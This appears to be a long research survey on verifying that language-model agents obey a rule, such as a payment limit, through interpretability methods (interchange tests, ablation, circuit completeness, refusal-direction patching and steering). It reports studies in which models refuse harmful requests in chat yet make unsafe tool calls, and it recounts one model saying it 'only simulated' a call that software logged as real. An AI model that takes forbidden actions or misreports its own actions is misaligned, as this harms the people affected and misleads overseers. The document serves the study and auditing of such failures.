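Copying along d changes the permitted invoice to (0.5, 0.5), which raises the result from 0 to 1. It changes the over-limit invoice to (0.5, −0.5), which lowers the result from 1 to 0. The direction therefore passes the interchange test both ways, using only values that real invoices produced. But in normal runs, nothing at this layer affects the payment. The edit takes information from x₁, which has no effect on the payment, and uses it to change x₂, which is otherwise always 0.

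Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that explanations most people would accept can also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how that team trained and evaluated its directions. They have a point, because networks often spread a variable over several neurons, and a direction that combines them isn't suspicious for that reason alone.

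For a verifier, spotting such cases matters more than settling the dispute over the word. One check is to compare full and partial copies. In the table, copying both numbers in full had no effect, while copying part of them did. This pattern is a warning sign but not proof, because in a real network other information at the same place may counteract the edit. The researcher can also check whether the numbers that later layers read vary at all across ordinary invoices, since x₂ never does in this example.

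### Ways to narrow the explanations

Limiting the test to linear maps would exclude the silly algorithm, but only if r is linear. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) looks for a reason for such linearity in the transformer's architecture. Attention heads copy information between tokens by multiplying it by fixed matrices, and the final layer computes each token's score as a weighted sum of the residual stream. If a later part of the model reads a feature as w · h, where h is the residual stream, only the component of h along w can affect the reading. This holds in every context, so the feature has to lie in a fixed linear subspace.

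To test the idea, researchers replaced the final layer of a two-layer transformer with a small non-linear network and trained the model to divide numbers modulo 97. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In some training runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, as models with ordinary final layers tend to, and the linear probe succeeded. So a non-linear readout allows non-linear representations but doesn't force the model to use them.

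The theorem assumes that something reads the feature linearly. This is reasonable for the final choice between "pay" and "refuse", because the model computes each token's score linearly. It is less certain for r in the middle of the network, where non-linear layers could combine several numbers to recover r, much as the modified final layer recovered the answer to the division. Even if r is linear, allowing only linear maps doesn't solve the problem of dormant routes, because d is a linear direction. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so even these maps may partly learn the task themselves.

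Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, instead test whether two networks share an algorithm, without having to identify it. They make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour. If the two networks share an algorithm, a variant of one should be as likely to resemble the other network as its own original. Two networks resemble each other if a linear transformation can turn one's activations into the other's. The resulting score, called congruity, is 1 if a variant is equally likely to resemble either network more closely, and 0 if it always resembles its original more closely.

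Researchers hand-built transformers that used six procedures to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four of the procedures sorted the list and two counted. Congruity was high between networks with the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 between pairs within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. On the task with the two names, congruity averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, but 0.73 and 0.92 within the families. This agrees with earlier research that found different circuits in the two families.

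The method could save a researcher some work, because an explanation of a small model may also apply to a larger one. It wouldn't show that either model obeys the payment limit, since two copies of B would be perfectly congruent. To make the variants, the researcher also has to decide first which components are unimportant. In Model D, the part that detects the rare invoice x\* looks unimportant on every other input. A researcher who changed that part would count the result as another implementation of the same algorithm, even though the change might remove the violation.

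In the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues propose stating every claim as a causal quantity. The researcher has to specify the quantity, the allowed interventions, and the explanations the evidence can't distinguish. For the payment model, the quantity might be the change in the refusal rate on over-limit invoices when r becomes false. The interventions might be interchanges at layer 14 between chat invoices for $300 and $720. The explanations left open would then include a $600 threshold and a second route to payment through tool calls.

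Joshi and colleagues apply Judea Pearl's ladder of causation to refusal. On the lowest rung, observation can show that information is readable from the activations, but not that the model uses it. On the middle rung, if editing the activations changes the refusal rate, researchers can claim an effect under the tested conditions, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect extends to new jailbreaks. The highest rung concerns a single case, such as which edit would have made the model refuse a particular jailbreak. They say that such claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic, because a researcher with the weights and the prompt can rerun that prompt with any particular edit. Extending the answer to other prompts is harder.

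They also include Arditi and colleagues' refusal paper among works that present correlations as causes. That is unfair to the paper's main result, which came from intervening on the model by ablating the refusal direction and by adding it.

Stating the claim this way shows which experiment would rule out a rival explanation, but doesn't itself rule any out. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. For instance, a researcher can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the data.

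### Model E keeps a spare copy

Even if r is the right variable, the model may store it in more than one place. Model E computes r twice, stores the copies as r₁ and r₂, and refuses if either is true. It pays if t ∧ ¬(r₁ ∨ r₂). Someone has requested every payment in the table. Model B has only one copy of r, so the edits apply to that copy.

| Invoice | Edit | Model B | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|
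| Over-limit | none | pays | refuses |
| Over-limit | set r₁ to false | pays | refuses |
| Over-limit | set r₂ to false | pays | refuses |
| Over-limit | set both to false | pays | pays |
| Permitted | set r₁ to true | pays | refuses |

E obeys the limit, but a researcher who has found only r₁ will see no change when they erase it, and may conclude that the model doesn't use it. Setting r₁ to true on a permitted invoice shows that the model does use it, because E then refuses the payment. If the model instead refused only when both copies were true, erasing either copy would allow the payment, and setting just one to true on a permitted invoice would have no effect. The transmission claim holds for E if R contains both copies, but not if it contains only one.

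Finding every copy by trial and error soon becomes impractical. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

GPT-2 small itself has backups of this kind. In 2022, Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced how the model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Some attention heads copy the name "Mary" to the output. When the researchers disabled those heads, others that had contributed little began to copy the name. In 2023, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues reported a similar effect for whole attention layers and called it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so could teach it to develop backups.

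Some of this *self-repair* doesn't require a backup. Before computing the output, a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Suppose the stream is (4, 3), with length 5, and the first number favours refusal. After rescaling, the first number is 4/5 = 0.8. Ablating a head that contributed 2 to it leaves (2, 3), with length about 3.61, so the first number becomes 2/3.61, or about 0.55, instead of the 0.4 it would have been with the old length. Rescaling therefore reverses about 39% of the drop, although no other component responded to the ablation. Rushing and Nanda identified this as one of the mechanisms of self-repair in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). They found that self-repair is usually incomplete and varies greatly between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect.

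Self-repair makes an ablation underestimate how much a component normally contributes. If erasing r changes few payments, the researcher should also record what the removed part contributed before the edit and how the later layers changed afterward. These measurements help distinguish B, where r contributes nothing to the choice, from E, where the first copy contributes and the second makes up for its loss.

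### Payments that bypass r

Model C has the opposite problem, since its tool calls reach payment without r. A researcher can look for such a bypass by fixing r at true ("over the limit") and trying to get the model to pay. If r controls every payment, no input should succeed. The test also works on permitted invoices, since the edit makes the model treat them as over the limit, and a company has many more of these than forbidden ones. When C receives a $300 invoice as a tool call with r fixed at true, it still pays, which shows that the payment bypassed r. The test can also help explain a wrongful payment, such as paying a $720 invoice. If the model refuses the invoice once r is set to true, it had misread the amount. If it still pays, the payment bypassed r.

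The search covers only the inputs someone tries, so it finds C's tool calls sooner than D's rare invoice. The search also depends on the edit fixing every copy of r. If the researcher misses a working copy, the model may pay through that copy, and the test result will look like a bypass when R is only incomplete.

In Joad and colleagues' experiments, some kinds of refusal survived the ablation of the safety direction, so refusal had more than one route. A payment model with several routes to "pay" would be more worrying, because an auditor who had studied only one of them might approve the model.

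### Keeping only the proposed circuit

A more systematic test covers everything the explanation leaves out. The researcher keeps the proposed circuit, replaces the activations of all other components with averages or with values from randomly chosen inputs, and measures how much of the behaviour remains. If the explanation is complete, these replacements shouldn't change the behaviour.

*Interpretability in the Wild* proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for the two-name task. With the other heads fixed at average values, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. That is a good score for explaining how the model usually works. But if a circuit for a payment limit had the same score, the missing 13% could be harmless noise or could include a route to forbidden payments, and the average score wouldn't show which.

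The score also depends on how the researcher replaces the other activations. Suppose someone proposes only r₁ as the circuit for E. If they set r₂ to false everywhere, E still behaves correctly on every invoice, and the circuit scores 100%. If they instead copy r₂ from random invoices, E will sometimes refuse permitted ones, and the score falls. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders reported that seemingly minor changes in the ablation method also had large effects on such scores in language models.

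*Interpretability in the Wild* therefore added a stricter test. For a set of components K within the circuit C, the researcher removes K from both the circuit and the full model M, and compares the scores F:

|F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)|.

If the circuit is complete, this difference should be small for every choice of K. In E, suppose C contains only r₁ and we remove r₁. The circuit can no longer refuse anything, but the full model still refuses because of r₂, so the difference reveals the missing copy. On GPT-2 small, the difference was small when the researchers chose K at random, but they found sets with a considerable difference when they searched for them deliberately.

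This test can also miss mechanisms that are inactive on the inputs used. On ordinary chat invoices, C's extra route through m and D's detector for x\* are both inactive. Removing or scrambling them may change nothing, so a circuit that omits them can score 100% on both tests. Copying m from a tool call into a chat run would expose C's route, but only if the replacement inputs include tool calls. A circuit is therefore complete only relative to the inputs that supply the activations, including the replacements.

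### Cammarata and Nanda on readable neurons

Another approach is to explain the whole network, so that no unexplained part can contain a bypass. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argues in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that this may be much easier than the field had assumed.

His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Cammarata now says it detects a V shape, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. He thinks most apparent mixtures arise through what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one concept and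 comes to detect related ones. One language neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

A neuron can respond in two ways, up or down, called its "poles". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large open model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. For GPT-2 XL, Hindustan Times reports that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, compared with the 1.7% of all 307,200 neurons that he had interpreted in 2023.

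These percentages measure different things. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* explains that the earlier effort counted 5,203 neurons for which GPT-4 could write a short explanation capturing more than half of the variance in their activity. "One main meaning" is a looser standard, since it allows offshoots and doesn't specify how much of the activity the meaning must predict. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, also warns against reading the results as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, although he considers the work a solid contribution.

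Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, also thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. His other objection, which is more relevant to verification, is that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, because neurons act in combination. In Hindustan Times's example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks.

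Model C is a small example of this. A researcher could label t, r and m correctly and still not know that the model pays when t ∧ (¬r ∨ m). The violation lies in how the model combines the variables. GPT-2 XL's neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and a rule may depend on more than two neurons.

Cammarata answers that each explanation limits what the neighbouring ones can be, as in a crossword, so the work gets easier as more of the network is explained. He thinks it may be easier to understand a whole network than to extract a vague concept such as deception from unexplained neurons. He calls the possibility that this is most of what interpretability needs "highly speculative", and the technical paper with the supporting evidence has not yet appeared.

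If he is right, readable neurons would help a lot with C. A researcher who sees a neuron labelled "tool call" feeding into the payment decision can test that connection without trying every pair. D is harder, because people label neurons by looking at the inputs that activate them. The neuron that detects x\* may not activate on any invoice in the collection, or it may activate weakly on something harmless and people would label it after that.

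## Following the signal from chat to tool calls

Model C refuses over-limit invoices in chat but pays them by tool call. Sending each invoice both ways reveals this mismatch. If C refuses 100 over-limit invoices in chat, it pays all 100 by tool call, whereas A pays none. The comparison doesn't apply to B, which also pays over-limit invoices in chat and so has no refusals to compare with its tool calls.

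In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on five open language models and then examined the models' internals for the cause.

### The same request with and without tools

The experiment uses 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. They form 768 matched triples, 384 harmful and 384 benign. Each triple contains an ordinary chat message, a version that gives the model tools, and a version that gives it tools and adds jailbreak-style pressure. The system prompt also varies between one that is neutral, one that stresses safety and one that encourages tool use.

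Each field has five tools, such as one that places trades or changes a student's grade, and each tool has its own check for a forbidden action. The 20 checks are short programs that inspect the tool's name and arguments. One flags a request for protected health information, `include_phi=True`. Another flags an approval ticket that is missing or reads "skip_approval". The checks wrongly flag only 1.4–3.4% of benign runs, but they examine one call at a time, so they could miss a transfer that the model splits in two.

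The main measure is *conditioned divergence*, the share of harmful requests refused in chat for which the model made an unsafe call in the matching tool run. Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat (75.3%). It made an unsafe call in the tool version of about 150 of those, so its conditioned divergence was about 52%.

Qwen made about 209 unsafe calls in all, which leaves 59 for the 95 requests it didn't refuse in chat, or 62%. So a request that Qwen refuses in chat is only slightly less likely to end in an unsafe call than one it accepts. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for every model.

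| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

None of the five models is a pure case of C, because refused requests lead to fewer unsafe calls in all of them, and to half as many in Llama. Command R looks safest mainly because it seldom uses tools. It made a call on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

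A system prompt that stressed safety cut conditioned divergence from 25% to 3% in Gemma and from 63% to 39% in Qwen, compared with the neutral prompt. Added pressure raised Qwen's overall divergence from 52% to 66% but made little difference to most of the other models.

Some of the unsafe calls may not have been attempts to act. In one transcript, Gemma declined to retrieve a restricted legal file, then offered to demonstrate how it would use the tool. It said it had "only simulated" the call, but the software logged a real one. Gemma had probably written the call as an illustration. An agent's software might well have executed it anyway, so the danger is real, but the cause may differ from C's.

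### The refusal direction in tool mode

Gupta and colleagues computed each model's refusal direction as the difference of means between harmful and benign chat prompts, at the last token before the reply. They then scored every prompt along this direction. They measured how far the score of a harmful request falls when the model has tools, and how well a low score predicts an unsafe call. Finally, they patched the score from the chat run into the matching tool run and counted how many unsafe calls disappeared.

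| Model | Average fall in score with tools | AUC for unsafe calls | Unsafe calls reversed by patching | Reversed by a safe call | Reversed by no call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 66.8 | 0.81 | 24% | 9% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.4 | 0.76 | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 26.4 | 0.77 | 34% | 6% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2,902 | 0.79 | 90% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.2 (not significant) | 0.86 | 13% | 3% | 9% |

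The AUC is the AUROC used earlier. Because of rounding, the last two columns don't always add up to the one before them. The falls differ so much because the models' activations differ in scale. In Mistral, harmful and benign chat prompts score about 7 apart, and the fall covers a fifth of that distance. In Gemma, they score about 18,500 apart, and the fall covers about 16%. So on average, a harmful request with tools still scores much closer to a harmful chat request than to a benign one.

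Llama's results show most clearly why prediction isn't enough. Its score predicts unsafe calls better than any other model's, yet the score doesn't measurably fall when Llama gets tools, and patching reverses a smaller share of unsafe calls in Llama than in any other model. A low score might only mark requests whose wording invites a tool call. The score might also reflect an output the network has already determined, since the researchers read it late in the network and just before the reply.

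The signal may still matter in Llama despite the patching result. Patching restores the score to its chat value, which changes it by only 0.2 on average. When Gupta and colleagues steered Llama by 9 along the same direction, unsafe calls fell from 52% to 36% of harmful requests. Patching measures how much the *fall* in the score contributes to unsafe calls, and the score itself may have a larger effect.

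### Whether the model acts and how safely

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the direction mainly governs whether the model acts rather than how safely it acts. Most reversed cases ended with no call, and 80–96% of the calls that patched models still made were unsafe.

But making no call is usually the right response to a harmful request. When Model A refuses a $720 invoice, for example, it makes no payment rather than a smaller one. The large share of reversals that ended in no call would be a fault only if the same edit also stopped legitimate calls, which the patching experiment didn't test because it covered only harmful requests.

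The steering experiment did include benign requests. At strength 11, Mistral made almost no unsafe calls, but it also used tools on only 5% of benign requests, down from 51%. At strength 5, unsafe calls fell from 27% to 17% while benign tool use stayed the same. Similarly, at the lowest strength, Qwen's unsafe calls fell from 54% to 39%, while its benign tool use fell only from 66% to 63%. Weak steering therefore reduces tool calls on harmful requests more than on benign ones, while strong steering suppresses tool use in general.

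*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) fitted a single direction for starting a tool call. Subtracting it suppressed calls in seven models, even for requests with no explicit command, and had more effect than subtracting a random direction of the same size. If a refusal direction overlaps with this one, a strong push along it could reduce unsafe calls simply by reducing all calls.

### What patching reveals about model C

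Several faults could make a payment model obey the limit in chat but break it in tool calls. Suppose an over-limit invoice scores 4.8 in chat, and the model refuses invoices that score above 3.7. In tool mode, the score might fall, the threshold might rise, or the model might pay without using the score, as C does. All three faults lead to the same wrongful payment, but edits can be used to distinguish them.

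| Fault in tool mode | Score | Refuses above | Action | After patching in 4.8 from chat | After steering the score to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker signal | 3.0 | 3.7 | pays | refuses | refuses |
| Higher threshold | 4.8 | 6 | pays | pays | refuses |
| Bypass (model C) | 4.8 | never | pays | pays | pays |

Patching r from chat doesn't change C's behavior because r is already true. The verifier then has to look for what differs between chat and tool calls. Setting m, the variable that marks a tool call, to false makes C refuse, which confirms that m triggers the bypass.

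Gupta and colleagues found that patching reversed only a minority of unsafe calls in four of the five models they tested. If they identified the right direction, a weaker signal can't explain all of the unsafe calls in those four models, and either of the other faults may explain the rest.

### Tools or wording

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the tools themselves caused the gap. The tool prompts name specific tools and the chat prompts don't, so the wording changes along with the tools.

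*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tests these changes separately in eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each harmful request stays the same, and only the instructions and tools around it change. The table gives Qwen3-8B's refusal rates.

| Setting | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 97% |
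| System prompt describes an agent, but no tools | 99% |
| Tools visible, but the model must answer in prose | 79% |
| Tools visible, and the model must use them | 54% |

Telling the models that they were agents had little effect on refusals, but showing them the tools reduced refusals even though they were instructed to answer in prose. Across the eight models, visible tools alone accounted for 23–62% of the total drop in refusals.

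Llama 3.1 8B had the largest drop, from 94% to 10%, but this result is harder to interpret because the model gave no reason for most of its chat refusals. Some of them may have meant only that it had no tools for the job. That explanation doesn't work for Qwen3-8B, since nearly all of its chat refusals mentioned harm.

The harm signal mostly persisted inside the models. A direction that Rodríguez and colleagues computed from chat prompts separated harmful from benign tool prompts with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.91. Scores along this direction shifted in tool mode, but no more than scores along typical random directions. Adding tools changes the whole prompt, so activations move in many directions at once. This weakens Gupta and colleagues' evidence for suppression, because they compared the fall in the refusal score with zero rather than with the change along random directions.

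Rodríguez and colleagues found that models refused fewer requests in tool mode than in chat when the requests had equal harm scores. They interpret this as a higher threshold, the second fault in the table above. This assumes that a given score means the same amount of harm in both settings. That may be wrong, because the harm directions computed separately from chat and tool prompts have a cosine similarity of only 0.22–0.71. A model might also represent part of the harm along a different direction once it has tools.

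They also found evidence that models use partly different neurons to produce the harm signal in the two settings. In all seven models with a standard architecture, disabling the neurons that contributed most to the signal in one setting reduced it there more than disabling the neurons selected for the other setting did. The same test on attention heads gave no consistent result. A verifier who had mapped the relevant neurons in chat would have to repeat at least some of that work for tool calls.

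### Whether the direction is at fault

The weak patching results may also mean that Gupta and colleagues edited the wrong direction. Arditi and colleagues, whose method they adapted, checked each candidate direction for side effects by removing it while the model processed harmless prompts and measuring how much the next-token probabilities changed. They measured the change as KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes, and rejected directions that exceeded a limit of 0.1.

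At the layers Gupta and colleagues used, only Command R's direction passed the check, scoring 0.04. Mistral scored 0.25, Llama 0.28, Qwen 1.59 and Gemma 11.34. For each model, they had picked the layer where the harmful and benign means were furthest apart, which was 81–84% of the way through the network. This rule favours late layers because activations tend to grow as successive layers add to the residual stream. A better layer may have been available for Qwen, where 4 of the 21 candidate layers passed, and for Llama, where 11 of 41 did. No candidate layer passed for Mistral or Gemma.

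The ablation results raise the same doubt. Removing a refusal direction raised refusals in chat from 78% to 94% in Qwen and from 66% to 100% in Gemma, when it should have reduced them. In Llama it lowered them from 69% to 62%, but removing the direction of the model's average activation lowered them further, to 34%. In tool mode, removing Qwen's refusal direction reduced unsafe calls from 46% of harmful requests to about 24%, although it should have increased them.

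Command R behaved more as expected. Removing its direction cut chat refusals from 68% to 33% and raised unsafe calls from 12% to 18%. Patching reversed 34% of its unsafe calls, but with only about 36 to reverse, the 95% confidence interval runs from 20% to 49%. The direction computed from chat has a cosine similarity of just 0.39 with the one computed from tool prompts, so even here the patch may have missed part of the signal.

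Gemma's 90% is the least trustworthy of the patching figures. It is based on about 39 unsafe calls, and Gemma's direction fails the side-effect check by a wide margin. The edit may have disrupted tool use in general. Patching along a random direction would have helped test this, but the paper reports random-direction controls for ablation, not patching.

All five directions come from comparing harmful prompts with benign ones, so they may represent harm more than refusal. Gupta and colleagues compared them with directions computed from refused and accepted harmful prompts and found high cosine similarities (0.69–0.86). But unsafe tool use may be a separate property. In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) studied guard models, which are trained to flag unsafe content. In these models, harmful content and unsafe tool use followed nearly orthogonal directions, and neither was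 a reliable proxy for the other. Agents may differ, since guard models judge other systems' actions instead of acting. Still, a direction for harmful chat requests could easily miss what makes a tool call unsafe.

Llama's results also differ between experiments in a way the paper doesn't explain. The behavioural experiment implies about 111 unsafe calls in 384 ordinary tool runs, but the patching experiment starts from an unsafe rate of 61% on 300 prompts, or about 183 unsafe calls. Something besides the choice of prompts probably changed between the experiments.

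The behavioural finding still holds because it doesn't depend on any direction. These five models often make unsafe calls on requests they refuse in chat, at least on this benchmark. The score is a useful warning sign, though nobody has shown that it would work as well on other prompts. Restoring the score as Gupta and colleagues did isn't enough to make the models safe. We can't tell from their experiments how much of the gap comes from a weaker refusal signal, because in most of the models it is doubtful that they edited such a signal. The models are small or older, and each test stops after a single turn without executing the call.

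### Refusing and calling in the same run

Conditioned divergence compares separate runs, so a model has no tool to call when it refuses in chat. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), on which Gupta and colleagues modelled their study, gave the models tools in every run. It counted a GAP whenever a model attempted a forbidden call but refused the request in its final reply. It tested six models that were current in February 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and collected 17,420 usable runs.

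Even when the system prompt stressed safety, all six models produced such cases, 219 in total, or about 5% of the runs with harmful requests. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its final reply in 266 runs, but it had attempted a forbidden call in 211 (79%) of them. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure was 7%.

These cases don't prove that the model had decided to refuse before it acted. The reply that counts comes after the last tool call, so a model could look up the data, notice it was sensitive and then decline to share it. In a third of the runs, software also blocked forbidden calls and told the model so. A refusal in those runs might only report the block. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that the order of calls and replies doesn't always reveal intent.

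They also found that a model can look safe by avoiding tools, as Command R did. Under the neutral prompt, Claude made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21–33% for the other models, but it made no calls at all in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, found that models sometimes refuse a request and call a tool in the same turn, which removes some of the doubt about timing. They gave seven open models harmful requests that included a web address, and a tool that could fetch the page. In 33.6% of the turns with a harmful fetch, the model also refused in writing. Fetching a page does little harm in itself, so this is weaker evidence about dangerous actions than a forbidden payment would be.

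Their control shows that the purpose of a request influences the tool call. When the user asked for a summary of the same page, the models fetched it 95–100% of the time. For harmful requests, the rate ranged from 8% in Mistral 7B to 90% in Mistral Nemo. Nawal and colleagues then replaced parts of the harmful requests with neutral phrases. Neutralising the requested operation, such as explaining how to produce something, changed the fetch rate by 19 percentage points on average, while neutralising the topic changed it by 8 points.

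Withholding a tool call didn't always prevent harm. Mistral 7B made no call on 273 of the harmful requests, but gave a harmful answer from memory in 64.5% of those cases. A verifier who counted only tool calls would have rated it the safest of the seven models.

Nawal and colleagues also tested whether the chat refusal signal can influence the tool call. They computed each model's refusal direction from actual refusals and compliant answers, which avoids one weakness of the direction Gupta and colleagues used. Compared with steering along a random direction, steering along the refusal direction lowered the fetch rate by 71 points in Mistral Nemo, 33 in Hermes 3 and 6 in Llama 3.1 8B, but raised it by 12 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The other three models gave no usable comparison. Chat refusal and tool use are therefore connected in some models, but the strength and sign of the connection vary.

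### Attempts to close the gap

Training on written refusals sometimes reduces harmful tool calls. Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests paired with refusals and 80 benign requests paired with ordinary answers, none of which included tool calls. This worked in three models. The rate of harmful fetches dropped by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral Nemo, 54.8 in Hermes 3 and 19.6 in Llama 3.1 8B, and all three still fetched at least 94.9% of the pages for benign requests.

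The same training damaged the other four models. Two stopped calling the tool for benign requests, one called it less often for them, and one produced repeated tool-call tokens. Each result comes from a single training run. Such training might close the bypass in a payment model like C, or it might only make the model refuse more firmly in chat, so the verifier would have to repeat the tool tests afterward.

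In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried a repair inside the network of agents that operate a phone by reading the screen and tapping it. One of these agents, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, identified 68.8% of misuse instructions as harmful when asked to judge them, but it carried out almost all of them when given them as tasks. On a real phone, it completed 39 of 50 tasks.

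Neurons that Sun and colleagues associate with safety were much less active when the model received an instruction as a task than when it judged the same instruction. Boosting these neurons restored refusals with only limited reported harm to ordinary use, which makes it a promising repair. But boosting would also work in a model whose tool calls don't normally depend on those neurons, just as steering made B refuse by setting off its fraud check. To show that the low activity caused the failures, the researchers would need to set the neurons to the values they had when the model judged the instruction, and check that harmless tasks still went ahead.

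A company can also enforce the rule with software outside the model. In *Mind the GAP*, such software blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the tools' output. This reduced leaks of that data by 6 to 31 points under the neutral prompt. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before. Blocking protects the company's money on the calls it covers, but it doesn't change how the model handles the limit.

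## Following it through long tasks and into robots

Suppose the payment agent reads its $500 limit in an email at step 2, opens a $720 invoice at step 5 and pays it at step 9. The tests of r so far took place within a single run of the network, on an input that contained everything the model needed. But an agent runs its network again at every step, each time with a different *context*, meaning the text and images available to the model at that moment.

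### From one step to a whole task

At step k, the model receives the context Hₖ and takes the action aₖ. Software executes the action and returns an observation oₖ₊₁, such as a new web page. The next context is

Hₖ₊₁ = C(Hₖ, aₖ, oₖ₊₁),

where C stands for whatever the agent's software does to assemble it. The simplest software just adds the action and the observation to the previous context. But a context has a maximum size, so software for long tasks also drops old material or replaces it with a summary, which developers call *compaction*.

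Even if a verifier has shown that r controls the action in every context from some set X, the agent may still pay the $720 invoice. The limit and the amount arrive three steps apart, and the model may never compare them, or the software may have dropped the email before step 9. Then r is false, and the model pays, as the rule h prescribes. The agent's actions also affect which contexts it meets later. If an edit at step 5 makes the agent write to the vendor instead of opening the payment form, every later context changes, and some may fall outside X. The researcher therefore has to let the task continue after an edit to learn how the edit affects it.

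The wrongful payment looks the same whatever the cause, but readings and edits at step 9 can tell the causes apart.

| What went wrong | Limit readable at step 9 | r readable at step 9 | After setting r to true | After putting the email back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model never compared the amount with the limit | yes | no | refuses | pays |
| The model compared them, but r didn't affect the payment | yes | yes | pays | pays |
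| The limit was gone from the context | no | no | refuses | refuses |

The refusal in the bottom right corner depends on the model making the comparison once it has the email again. A model can also work out r at step 5 and lose it by step 9. A verifier who read the activations only at step 9 would wrongly conclude that the model had never made the comparison.

### Harm that no single screen contains

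In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a computer by reading screenshots, clicking and typing. In one task, a colleague's email asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page records that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Another describes the session as a 40 °C hot tub. Each page is harmless on its own, and no page contains both facts. The agent needs at least 10 to 12 steps to read the email, fill in the booking form, confirm and reply.

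The benchmark has 600 such tasks, each in five variants:

- the harm appears only when the agent combines the screens;
- a safe twin changes one fact, so that the water is 32 °C;
- the requester's email states the danger in one sentence;
- the user's instruction contains that sentence;
- the user's instruction quotes the requester saying it.

The booking site's log shows whether the agent confirmed the harmful booking. The main results leave out 150 tasks in which the fact about the person is in an email that the agent has no reason to open.

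General-purpose open-weight and flagship models carried out the harmful task in 17.5–91.6% of runs when the harm was apparent only from information spread across several screens, and in 1.1–22.0% when the user stated the danger. The same models completed 91.8–99.6% of the matching safe tasks, so they could do the work and weren't refusing everything. The table shows three of these models with and without *thinking*, in which a model writes out its reasoning before each action.

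| Model | Harm, only across screens | Harm, danger stated in email | Harm, danger stated by user | Safe twin completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 91.6% | 81.1% | 10.9% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, thinking | 47.3% | 28.4% | 1.6% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 78.0% | 57.6% | 7.4% | 99.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, thinking | 51.9% | 18.0% | 2.1% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | 70.9% | 54.9% | 16.9% | 94.4% |
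| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, thinking | 17.5% | 6.1% | 1.1% | 93.0% |

A general reminder to check the screens for danger helped less than stating the danger. The reminder lowered DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's harmful rate from 50% to 28% with thinking, and from 78% to 56% without it.

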